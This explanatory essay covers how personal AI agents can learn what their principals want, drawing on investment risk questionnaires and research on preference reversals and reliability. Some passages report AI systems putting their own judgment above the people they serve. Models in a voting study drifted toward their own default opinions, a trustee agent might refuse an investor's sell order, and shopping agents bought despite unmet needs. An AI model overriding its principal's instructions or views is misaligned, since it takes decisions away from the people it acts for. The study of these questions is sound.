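# Eliciting a principal's true goals before an AI agent acts for them

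## How a person hands a decision to an agent

Delegation means letting someone else decide and act for you, as when a homeowner lets an estate agent negotiate a sale or a saver lets a fund manager pick shares. Economists call the person who hands over the decision the principal and whoever takes it on the agent. They have studied this relationship for decades, mostly because agents sometimes serve their own interests instead of the principal's.

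A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases or trades, on behalf of one person, its principal. If a chatbot recommends a hotel in the wrong town, the person may notice the mistake before booking. An agent that books the hotel itself removes that chance, so it needs a fairly good idea beforehand of what its principal wants.

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, such as a form, an interview or a search through old receipts. It can draw on two kinds of evidence. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a questionnaire, an interview or a written instruction. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. The two can disagree. Someone may say they hate changing planes and still book the connecting flight every time to save fifty dollars.

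Personal agents reached the general public in the autumn of 2026. In September Meta released Muse, which can open a browser, fill in forms, send email, book travel, buy things and keep working on a task after its user closes the app, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. In November OpenAI added a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026). People are much more willing to use agents than to let them pay. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. It found that 68% used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had requested, and only 15% would share financial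 information with one. Spending through agents is growing fast from a very small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the payment-security company's network of merchants, put agent orders around Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Yet the payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026), compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend in 2025.

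The preference about payment that SEON's respondents stated roughly matches the one Stripe's customers showed in their behavior, but both are hard to interpret. Amazon blocks Muse from its site, as Mousicos noted in *Agentic AI* (2026), so low spending partly reflects where agents can shop. Stated trust also depends on how the question is worded. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,065 US consumers, published by Visa, in which 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% would trust Visa to manage transactions made by agents.

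### From instruction to ticket

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but did not tell the agent to avoid. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the traveller cannot undo the mistake.

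Delegation has six steps: a question, an answer, the agent's model of the person, the choice of an option, the action, and a later check. An error can occur at any step.

In the flight example, the agent started work when it could have asked how long a wait was acceptable or whether the dates could move. Omissions like this are hard for either side to notice because the traveller does not know what information the agent lacks, and the agent does not know what the traveller forgot to mention. The form of a question can also mislead. An agent that opens with "What is your maximum price?" turns the conversation towards money before the traveller has thought about anything else.

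The traveller then answers, in this case with the word "cheapest". People leave out what seems too obvious to say, and hardly anyone thinks to add that they would rather not sleep in an airport. They also use words loosely, so "cheapest" may mean "cheap, within reason". Or the traveller may not yet know what they prefer, because they have never weighed a day of waiting against a sum of money.

From the answer the agent builds a model of the person, meaning whatever it uses to rank options on their behalf. In an investment firm's software this may be a single number. In an agent built on a language model it may be no more than the text of the conversation, together with what the model learned in training about travellers in general. Some invented fares show what can go wrong. Suppose one ticket costs $900 with a 26-hour layover and another costs $980 with a 3-hour layover, and suppose that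 the traveller's real cost is the fare plus *w* dollars for every hour of waiting:

cost = fare + *w* × hours

An agent that takes "cheapest" literally buys the $900 ticket. The instruction included no value for *w*, but the agent needs one to rank the flights, and ignoring layovers sets it to zero. The two tickets are equally good when 900 + 26*w* = 980 + 3*w*, or when *w* is about $3.48, so any traveller who would pay more than that to avoid an hour in an airport gets the wrong ticket. The agent could also err in the other direction, by assuming that this traveller values time as a business traveller does and spending hundreds of dollars to save an afternoon.

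Even with the right model, the agent can choose badly. It may miss a better itinerary, misread a baggage fee or forget that more than one airport serves Washington. At the next step, the action, it may enter the wrong date or misspell the passenger's name. But the action matters mainly because it makes earlier errors harder to correct. A misunderstanding about layovers can be cleared up in one sentence before the purchase, but afterwards it can cost the whole fare.

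Only the later check remains, and it is weaker than it looks. The traveller receives a confirmation for $900 that does not list the $980 flight. With nothing to compare, they may be pleased with the price until they read the itinerary properly. If they then complain, the agent has to interpret the complaint, which is another elicitation problem. "No more layovers like that" could mean no long layovers, no overnight layovers or no layovers at all.

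### Disloyalty, incompetence and silence

The traveller could have got the same bad ticket for different reasons. The agent might have had other aims, for instance because its operator earned a commission from one airline. It might have been incompetent and failed to find the better flight, or invented a flight. Or it might have been loyal and competent but never learned that the traveller minded long layovers.

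Economists have traditionally worried most about agents whose aims differ from the principal's, and the same worry applies to AI agents. Muse is free to use, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover its running costs with fees on the purchases its agents make. Meta would then earn money when the agent buys something but not when it advises waiting for the sales, though this is not evidence that Muse pushes people to buy.

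Ellis and Huang distinguish the same three sources of trouble: an agent's own preferences, its technical limitations, and a principal's inability to put their preferences into words. They regard the last as the main one in their own experiment, in which people instructed an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. Elicitation is meant to solve this last problem. If a traveller never mentioned layovers, neither paying the agent differently nor giving it a better search engine will help. The agent has to ask about them, look at past bookings or make a sensible guess.

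The line between an incompetent agent and a silent principal is not perfectly sharp, though. A good human travel agent would have asked about the layover. An AI agent that fails to ask could be called both badly informed and bad at its job.

In November, Visa (2026) released a benchmark in which 22 AI models had three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The shopper was also an AI agent, as Roberts explained in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (2026), and it volunteered only some of the needs on its list. In one task, the shopper mentioned a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a supplier, but not the budget, gaming or a video format for family films. To pass, a model had to uncover every need and then make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing.

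The models passed 57.2% of runs. The five that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% on average, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. That gap is easy to overinterpret because the rules guarantee some of it, since no run could pass with a need still hidden. Models that ask better questions are probably also better shoppers in other ways.

More worryingly, the models bought something anyway in 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs. Visa's figure combines purchases that went against needs the model had identified with purchases made before the model had identified all the needs. It therefore shows that agents often buy despite missing information, but not how much of the trouble came from that and how much from incompetence.

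The benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because Visa's simulated shopper has a complete list of needs from the start and the agent only has to draw it out. Visa points out that human shoppers often begin without such a list.

### Why investment advice is the best comparison

Investment firms acted on clients' stated wishes long before AI agents existed, and they have long had to ask about a client's aims first, in many countries because the law requires it. As a result, the field has more useful records for researchers than most other trades that act for private customers. These records include written questions, written answers, and account records of what the same clients later did with their money.

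The comparison has limits. Investing is the simpler case because much of what a firm needs to know comes down to one trade-off, between a higher expected return and a greater chance of loss, whereas a television has a dozen features that a buyer may or may not care about. But the result of an investment is harder to check. The buyer finds out within a day whether the television works with the games console, while an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a portfolio suited them, and a sensible portfolio can still do badly in that time.

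The two things that matter most about a client here are risk tolerance and risk capacity, which people confuse in everyday speech. Risk tolerance is how much financial risk a person is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss their finances can absorb, which depends on factors such as how secure their income is, what else they could sell, and how soon they must spend the money. A retired person who enjoys a gamble but needs the savings next spring for a new roof has high tolerance and low capacity. A well-paid thirty-year-old who feels ill whenever the market drops has low tolerance and high capacity. The distinction also applies to the traveller to Washington, who may be relaxed about a tight connection but have little capacity for delay, because the wedding is that afternoon.

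Firms measure these things with a risk-profiling questionnaire, whose score places an investor in a risk category. The questions below are invented examples of common types.

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your investments fall by 20% in three months. What do you do? | Sell everything | Sell some | Wait | Buy more |
| Which range of results over one year would you accept? | −2% to +5% | −8% to +12% | −15% to +22% | −30% to +40% |
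| When will you need most of this money? | Within 2 years | In 3 to 5 years | In 6 to 10 years | In more than 10 years |

Firms usually add up the points for each answer. In this example the total runs from 3 to 12, and a firm might call 3 to 5 cautious, 6 to 9 balanced and 10 to 12 adventurous. It then matches each category to a portfolio, with more shares for adventurous clients and more bonds and cash for cautious ones. Some firms give certain questions extra weight, but they still reduce their model of the person to one number and then to one category.

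The first two questions concern tolerance and the third concerns capacity, so adding the scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A bold investor who would buy more after a fall and accepts the widest range of results, but needs the money next year for a house deposit, scores 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and gets a balanced portfolio. A nervous saver who would sell some after a fall, accepts the second-widest range and will not touch the money for twenty years scores 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and gets the same portfolio. Both may have answered every question truthfully, but the house buyer could still lose a good part of the deposit in one bad year.

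A common remedy is to score tolerance and capacity separately and use the lower result. The house buyer's rating then drops to cautious, and the saver's stays at balanced.

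## What counts as a person's true goal

A person can want something in several senses, and these can call for opposite actions. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a share fund in January and tells her agent that she wants high growth. In March the market crashes, her holding falls to $65,000, and she tells the agent to sell everything. A year later, her holding would have been worth $95,000, and she regrets selling. Was her true goal to get high growth, as she said in January, or to get out of the market, as she said in March?

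### Four candidates

Her stated preferences don't settle what her true goal is, because they conflict. She first said "high growth" and later said "sell everything", which is a much clearer instruction. An agent that follows her latest statement would sell, while one that follows her most carefully considered statement would probably hold. Nothing she said indicates which rule the agent should use.

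Her revealed preference is no easier to interpret. She chose shares over cash in January, then cash over shares in March. If she lost her job in February, the two choices are consistent, because her risk capacity had fallen. But if only her mood had changed, the record of her choices gives no reason to weight one more than the other. It also leaves out her regret, unless she acts on it by buying back in.

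Many economists would set both aside in favour of her informed preference, meaning what she would choose if she were informed and calm. The best-known version comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

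Her regret at selling doesn't settle the matter, even though she is now informed and calm, because part of what she now knows is that prices recovered, which nobody could have known in March. Had the fund fallen by another third, she would probably be glad she sold. So "informed" has to mean informed about the odds, such as how often prices recovered after past crashes and how long that took, and about herself. If she had known in January that she tends to panic, she might have put only half her money into shares and kept the rest in cash. The same crash would then have left her with $82,500, and perhaps she could have sat through that. Her informed preference may therefore match neither of the things she asked for. Nobody can observe that preference, so the agent has to estimate it, and some of the agent's own assumptions will end up in the estimate.

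Finally, her true goal might be a constructed preference, one that forms only as she answers questions about it. Suppose the agent had asked in January what she would do if her $100,000 fell to $65,000. She might have pictured a crash for the first time and settled on half shares, half cash. If the agent had instead asked how much she hoped to retire on, she might have settled just as sincerely on all shares. Either conclusion would be her own, but an agent designed to help people form their preferences has a large influence on which conclusion they reach, because it chooses the questions.

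### The argument for asking

The usual case for asking people before acting for them depends on four premises, though hardly anyone spells them out:

1. The person has a preference before anyone asks.
2. The person has access to it and can report it.
3. The question does not change it.
4. It will still hold when the agent acts.

If all four are true, the agent can learn the person's goal from an honest answer. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses an old story about three baseball umpires to introduce some alternatives. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Likewise, people may report their existing preferences with some error, know them with certainty, or have none until somebody asks. Slovic, a psychologist, thinks the evidence, much of it from experiments with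 simple bets, mostly supports the third view.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about the same bets in two different ways. One of their pairs looked like this (the names are added here for convenience):

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
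| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

The two bets pay almost the same on average, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask for more money for it than for the other bet.

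The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but when students chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only about 6% of the time.

No money was at stake in that experiment. In a later one, 14 students made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for real winnings. They still reversed in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

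Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by how people set prices. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win, here $16 or $4, and lowers it too little to account for the chance of losing. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the probabilities count for more. Consistent with this, students asked on average $3.56 more than the expected value for long shots and 7 cents less for safe bets. Slovic also describes a test in which some of the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of cash. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as one would expect if pricing in dollars draws attention to dollar prizes.

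In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They drew up thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted when they ran their own experiments. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

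These results are hard to reconcile with the premise that the question doesn't affect the answer, but they are weaker evidence that no preference existed beforehand. The students may have preferred the safe bet and been bad at naming prices. A 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman fits that reading, since it traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpriced long shots. Slovic warns, however, that calling them "overpriced" does not establish that the choice reveals the true preference. The market experiments are also ambiguous, because the penalties could have helped people discover what they wanted or merely trained them to be consistent.

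Preference reversals also occur without gambling. In the same 1990 study, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher cash value on the later payment 75% of the time. A savings agent could therefore conclude that a client is impatient if it asks them to choose between the payments, or patient if it asks them to price each one.

People also get little warning that their preferences are reversing. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they did not. After one session, Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, she asks whether he is satisfied with his bids and choices,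 and he says yes. Yet if he paid 550 points for the long shot, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred and sold that for 400, he would lose 150 points without playing either bet. An agent that only asked him whether he was sure would not have discovered this inconsistency.

### Arbitrary anchors

Even the prices people put on ordinary products, which are more familiar than bets, can depend on an arbitrary number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which are effectively random. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average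 of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

A fifth of that class is eleven people, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But the direction was the same for all six products, and the students' rankings of the products hardly changed. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students knew which products they preferred but apparently had no particular price in mind for them.

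To rule out the possibility that people did not know enough about the products, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which people could experience in full over headphones. They played it to students and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then wanted about 40 cents on average to listen to such noises, and the 50-cent group about 60. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds. Within each group, though, people sensibly asked more for longer noises. In another version, students ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the ranking did not depend on the number they had started with.

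Whether a person has a preference before being asked depends on the question. People seem to know which of two outcomes they prefer more often than they have a specific amount in mind. An investor may know that she would rather lose 10% than 35%, and that she wants more growth than a savings account gives. If an agent asks her for the largest loss she could accept, she may have to make up a number.

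The influence of a made-up amount can also last. In a further experiment, students considered 10, 50 and 90 cents as payment for listening to three different noises, some in rising order and others in falling order. By the end everyone had seen the same numbers, but those who began with 90 cents still asked for more than those who began with 10 (63 cents against 45). Ariely and colleagues conclude that people try to stay consistent with their first answer. If an agent checks an answer by asking again, the second answer may therefore agree with the first only because the person remembers it.

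### Whether a preference lasts

Even a real, correctly reported preference is of little use if the person no longer holds it when the agent acts. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. They must have known that hunger comes and goes, but their choices still reflected the time of day when they chose. An investor who fills in a form after a long run of rising prices may likewise give answers that reflect the moment.

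Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shift while they are making a decision and then shift back. The change was gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They interpret this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. Yet the return to a baseline suggests that people had some preferences before the decision and kept them afterward. The result is also slightly at odds with the anchoring effects that did not fade. Those effects may have lasted because the students with headphones were naming one price after another and could remember what they had just said.

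None of the four premises is entirely false. An agent can rely more on a person's answer when it asks them to choose between two realistic options shortly before it acts than when it asks them for a figure months ahead. Even this may not help with the crash investor, who made a realistic choice each time.

### Judging welfare when choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for a person from choices alone, without guessing at hidden preferences. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf should treat as irrelevant, such as the moment of choosing or a random number in view. Under their rule, option *x* is better for the person than option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the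 ancillary conditions.

Suppose two funds hold identical shares and one charges twice the fee. If the investor never picks the more expensive fund when the cheaper one is available, the rule ranks the cheaper one higher, and the agent can buy it. But she has sometimes chosen shares over cash and sometimes the reverse, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule never ranks an option she chose as worse for her than one she turned down. However, it often gives no answer, including on the choice between shares and cash, where she most needs one.

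Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow a choice to be disregarded when the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they want to be injured. The investor's choice to sell in March would likewise be disregarded if she wrongly believed that a broad share fund was about to become worthless, but it would count if she understood the odds and sold because she could not bear to watch.

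That leaves a conflict between a choice made in advance and a choice made in the moment. Some people would trust her January choice because she was not yet frightened, while others would trust her March choice because only then did she feel what a loss was like. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone cannot settle this. Asking her in January whether the agent should obey her in March would not help, they argue, because her answer would be another choice made in advance and so could not show that such choices deserve priority.

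### The dispute over an inner rational self

Infante and colleagues object to what they call preference purification, which means correcting people's choices to find out what they really want. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing lapses of attention and self-control would reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

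The main argument is a thought experiment. An ordinary man called Joe tends to choose cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he can't calculate how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. If his reasoning leaves the choice open, he can take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of logic. Joe's varying choices would then not be errors, and there would be no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover.

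This argument is more persuasive for some decisions than others, as Infante and colleagues accept. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has made a mistake by any reasonable standard. The crash investor's case is in between. She could be wrong about how often markets recover, and an agent could correct that. But deciding how many sleepless nights to accept for an extra $30,000 looks much more like choosing between cake and fruit.

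Defenders of purification have replied that it does not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a hidden process of perfect reasoning. On this view, one can ask which preferences would make the investor's attitudes coherent without assuming that she already has them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it is less clear that it helps an AI agent, because more than one set of preferences could make her attitudes coherent. For example, she could accept crashes or give up on high growth.

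Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers to reach a decision, without claiming to have found what the patient truly wanted. A risk score seems to do the same thing, and an agent would be more honest if it presented its model of a client as a working simplification that the client may correct.

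### Delegate or trustee

In a similar debate, political theorists have long argued over whether representatives should act as delegates, who do what their constituents ask for, or as trustees, who do what they judge to be best for their constituents. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his own judgement to follow their opinion would be betraying them.

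Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave language models both roles. They used a model to write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters and then had four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, vote on policies on each voter's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter in the short and the long term, and Fulay and colleagues combined the estimates. In the simpler of their two methods the formula was:

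value = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the short term. In an invented example for the crash, selling is worth 90 to the investor in the short term, because of the relief, and 40 in the long term. Holding is worth 20 in the short term and 70 in the long term. The weighted score is then 40 + 50α for selling and 70 − 50α for holding. The two are equal at α = 0.3, so a trustee sells if α is higher than that and holds if it is lower.

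On issues where experts largely agree, trustees that put most weight on the long term usually voted more as the experts would. Delegates supported restricting carbon emissions for 75% of profiles, and these trustees did so for nearly 100%. On contested issues, the trustees moved towards the model's default, meaning the position it took when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Among Republican profiles, agreement with the models' defaults on contested issues rose from 19% to 62%, while among Democratic profiles it fell from 92% to 86%.

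The trustees' agreement with experts is only limited reassurance, because every model's default already matched the expert view on the consensus issues. There too, the trustees were moving towards the models' own opinions. The experiment cannot show whether they had worked out what was good for the voter or had merely replaced the voter's opinion with a better-informed one. And because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their views correctly or the trustees served them well. The results do show that a model told to pursue someone's long-term interest may fill in much of that interest from its own views. For example, an investment agent that generally favours low-cost index funds might conclude that they are in every client's long-term interest.

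When the crash investor orders a sale in March, an agent acting as a delegate sells. An agent acting as a trustee may refuse, depending on α and on scores it has estimated. If the company behind the agent sets α, the company decides how much her fear should count. She could set α herself in January, which would at least make the decision hers, but she would again be deciding in advance for herself during a crash.

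## Whether people give the same answer twice

The crash investor gave her agent opposite instructions in January and March, but a lot had happened in between. People also contradict themselves when nothing has happened. A client who fills in the same risk-profiling questionnaire on two quiet days a month apart often gets different scores. Perhaps she skimmed a question the first time, had just paid a large repair bill the second time, or hesitated between two answers and happened to pick the other one. An agent that sees only one of these scores cannot know how much it would have differed on another day.

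Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result each time it is used on the same person. It is separate from validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its designers want it to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

### Scores and errors

Psychologists usually think about reliability with a very simple model:

observed score = true score + error

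The "true score" is the average score a person would get over many sittings if they could forget each one and did not change between them. This is a more modest idea than a person's true goal. The error is the difference between that average and the score on a given day. The standard model assumes that errors are positive as often as negative, and that the error on one day is unrelated to the true score or to the error on any other day.

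If so, the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Researchers usually estimate how consistently people answer by giving them the same test twice and correlating the two sets of scores. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a correlation of 0.8, usually between tests taken one to two weeks apart, as the benchmark for a reliable measure.

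Suppose a questionnaire meets that benchmark and its scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the scores is 100, of which 80 comes from real differences between clients and 20 from error. The errors therefore have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points.

An error of this size matters because firms sort scores into categories. Suppose each category is 10 points wide, "balanced" runs from 45 to 55, and a client's true score is 50. She lands in the wrong category whenever her result is more than 5 points too high or too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 26% of the time. A client with a true score of 53, closer to the border, lands in the wrong category about 36% of the time. If the first client takes the test twice, her two results have a 42% chance of falling in different categories.

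The same calculation for other levels of reliability gives:

| Reliability | Standard deviation of the errors | Chance that a mid-category client lands in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2 points | 11% |
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 0.6 | 6.3 points | 43% |
| 0.25 | 8.7 points | 56% |

The model can also be used to interpret an extreme score. A client who scores 70 on the questionnaire with reliability 0.8, where the mean is 50, probably has a true score nearer 66 (50 + 0.8 × 20). Very high scores come disproportionately from people whose error that day was upward, so an agent that treats 70 as her true score will, on average, take too much risk.

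A firm can reduce the error by asking more questions. If one question has reliability *r*, then *k* questions of the same quality have a combined reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten questions that each have a reliability of only 0.3 have a combined reliability of 0.81, but only if their errors are independent and so tend to cancel. If a client fills in the form just after reading about a bank failure, her mood may push all ten answers in the same direction, and adding ten more questions will not help much.

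### What happens on a second test

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a day of tests in Basel or Berlin, which produced 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitudes, such as whether people generally saw themselves as risk-takers. Nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon. Eight covered how often people did risky things in daily life, including smoking, gambling and drug use.

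Six months later, 109 of the participants took all the tests again. The average correlation between first and second results was 0.68 for self-reported attitudes, 0.65 for reports of risky activities and 0.46 for the behavioural tasks. With so few people, the figure for the tasks is rough (plausible range 0.29 to 0.63), but it is probably lower than the figure for attitudes. The greater consistency of the self-reports challenges the view, common among economists, that self-reports are unreliable and only choices with real consequences reveal how people feel about risk.

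Frey and colleagues found that answers varied about as much between people on the self-reports as on the tasks, so the self-reports were not consistent over time merely because nearly everyone gave the same answer to every question. They suggest that people answer a general question about risk by recalling many real episodes, which they can still recall six months later. In a lottery task, people may have to construct a preference on the spot.

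Combining measures can improve consistency, but not always. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from what the 39 measures had in common, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 across the six months, the second-highest figure for any measure or factor in the study. But a factor that combined several of the lottery tasks was not much more consistent than the tasks themselves, perhaps because a person's passing state of mind affected all of them in similar ways, so the errors did not cancel. The behavioural tasks contributed almost nothing to the general factor. Measuring the general factor also took a full day of testing, and few people would accept that before letting an agent buy a fund.

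A much larger dataset gives lower figures. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 long-running surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Their model separates random error, which lowers the correlation between two tests however soon the second one follows, from real change, which lowers it more as the gap grows. The estimated reliability, with real change taken out, was 0.61 for self-reported attitudes, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. If a firm's questionnaire were only as reliable as the average self-report, a client in the middle of a 10-point category would be placed in the wrong category more than 40% of the time.

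That comparison is a bit unfair to questionnaires, because most of the self-reports in these surveys were single questions. Most of the behavioural tasks combined several choices, yet as a group they were still the least reliable. Even investment tasks, which look most like the decisions a financial agent would make, had an estimated reliability of only 0.33.

Bagaïni and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether extra questions improve reliability. In their model, measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions. But the number of questions explained less than 0.1% of the variation among all the test–retest correlations. The two results may be compatible, since the measures with the most items were largely the unreliable behavioural tasks, which would hide any benefit of extra questions in other measures.

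Reliability also depended on the subject of the question. Among reports of risky activities, estimated reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. People presumably know whether they smoke, so an agent should expect steadier answers about plain facts of someone's life than about how they would feel in a situation they have hardly thought about.

### Asking again straight away

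Over six months people can change their minds for good reasons. To find out whether they are consistent over a few minutes, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, repeated questions within a single session. Their 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries and received the winnings from one randomly selected round. One pair, converted into dollars, looked like this:

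| | Possible payments | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lottery | $1.90 (75% chance) or $3.85 (25% chance) | $2.39 |
| Swingy lottery | $0.80 (50% chance) or $4.70 (50% chance) | $2.75 |

In the first part of the session, students answered each pair several times, with other questions in between, without being told to expect repeats. Later they answered some of the pairs three times in a row, and knew in advance that they would. When the repeats were spaced out, 90% of students answered at least one pair inconsistently, and 71% still did when the repeats were in a row.

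These headline figures exaggerate how erratic students were, because each student had several chances to be inconsistent. On each of the four difficult pairs, where neither lottery was obviously better, 39% to 51% of students gave mixed answers when the repetitions were spaced out. Almost everyone was consistent on the pairs with an obviously better option, such as a sure 103 tokens against a sure 98.

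In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who had varied their answers to questions in a row said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Under the error model, these mixed answers would be slips. Only one round counted, so picking the steady lottery twice and the swingy one once amounted to letting chance decide between them at odds of two to one. When Agranov and Ortoleva offered to have a computer flip a coin for the students, at a cost of one token (5 cents), 29% accepted at least once.

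Students who see the same question three times in a row may guess that the experimenter wants variety, and they may not think carefully when only a few dollars are at stake. Agranov and Ortoleva partly addressed the second concern by running one question again with stakes ten times higher, and half of the students still gave mixed answers. Mixed answers also came from 34% of students who chose between payments at different dates and 42% of those who chose how to divide money between participants.

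Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the inconsistency and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. People mixed their answers more when the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted.

If people vary their answers on purpose, there may be no single option they "really" prefer for an agent to find by averaging those answers. A client who picks the share fund twice and the bond fund once might be happiest with some of each. An investment agent can split the money between the two funds, but a travel agent booking a flight has to choose one.

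### How well anyone could predict an inconsistent person

Inconsistency limits how well an agent can predict someone, though the limit is easy to get wrong. Suppose a man chooses between soup and a sandwich every day and picks soup 85% of the time, with each day's choice independent of the last. The chance that he makes the same choice on two given days is the chance of soup twice plus the chance of a sandwich twice:

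0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

He therefore repeats his earlier choice only 74.5% of the time, but an agent that has worked out that he usually has soup, and predicts it every day, will be right 85% of the time.

The agent does better because his earlier choice is a noisy guide to what he usually wants. On some days he chose the sandwich, and a prediction for the next day based on that choice would probably be wrong. An agent's match rate, the share of a person's choices it predicts correctly, can therefore be higher than the person's agreement with themselves. Dividing this agent's match rate by 74.5%, as if that were the best possible result, would give a score of 114%. No one who knew only his habits could have predicted his choices on the other 15% of days, so those errors are not evidence that the agent has misunderstood him.

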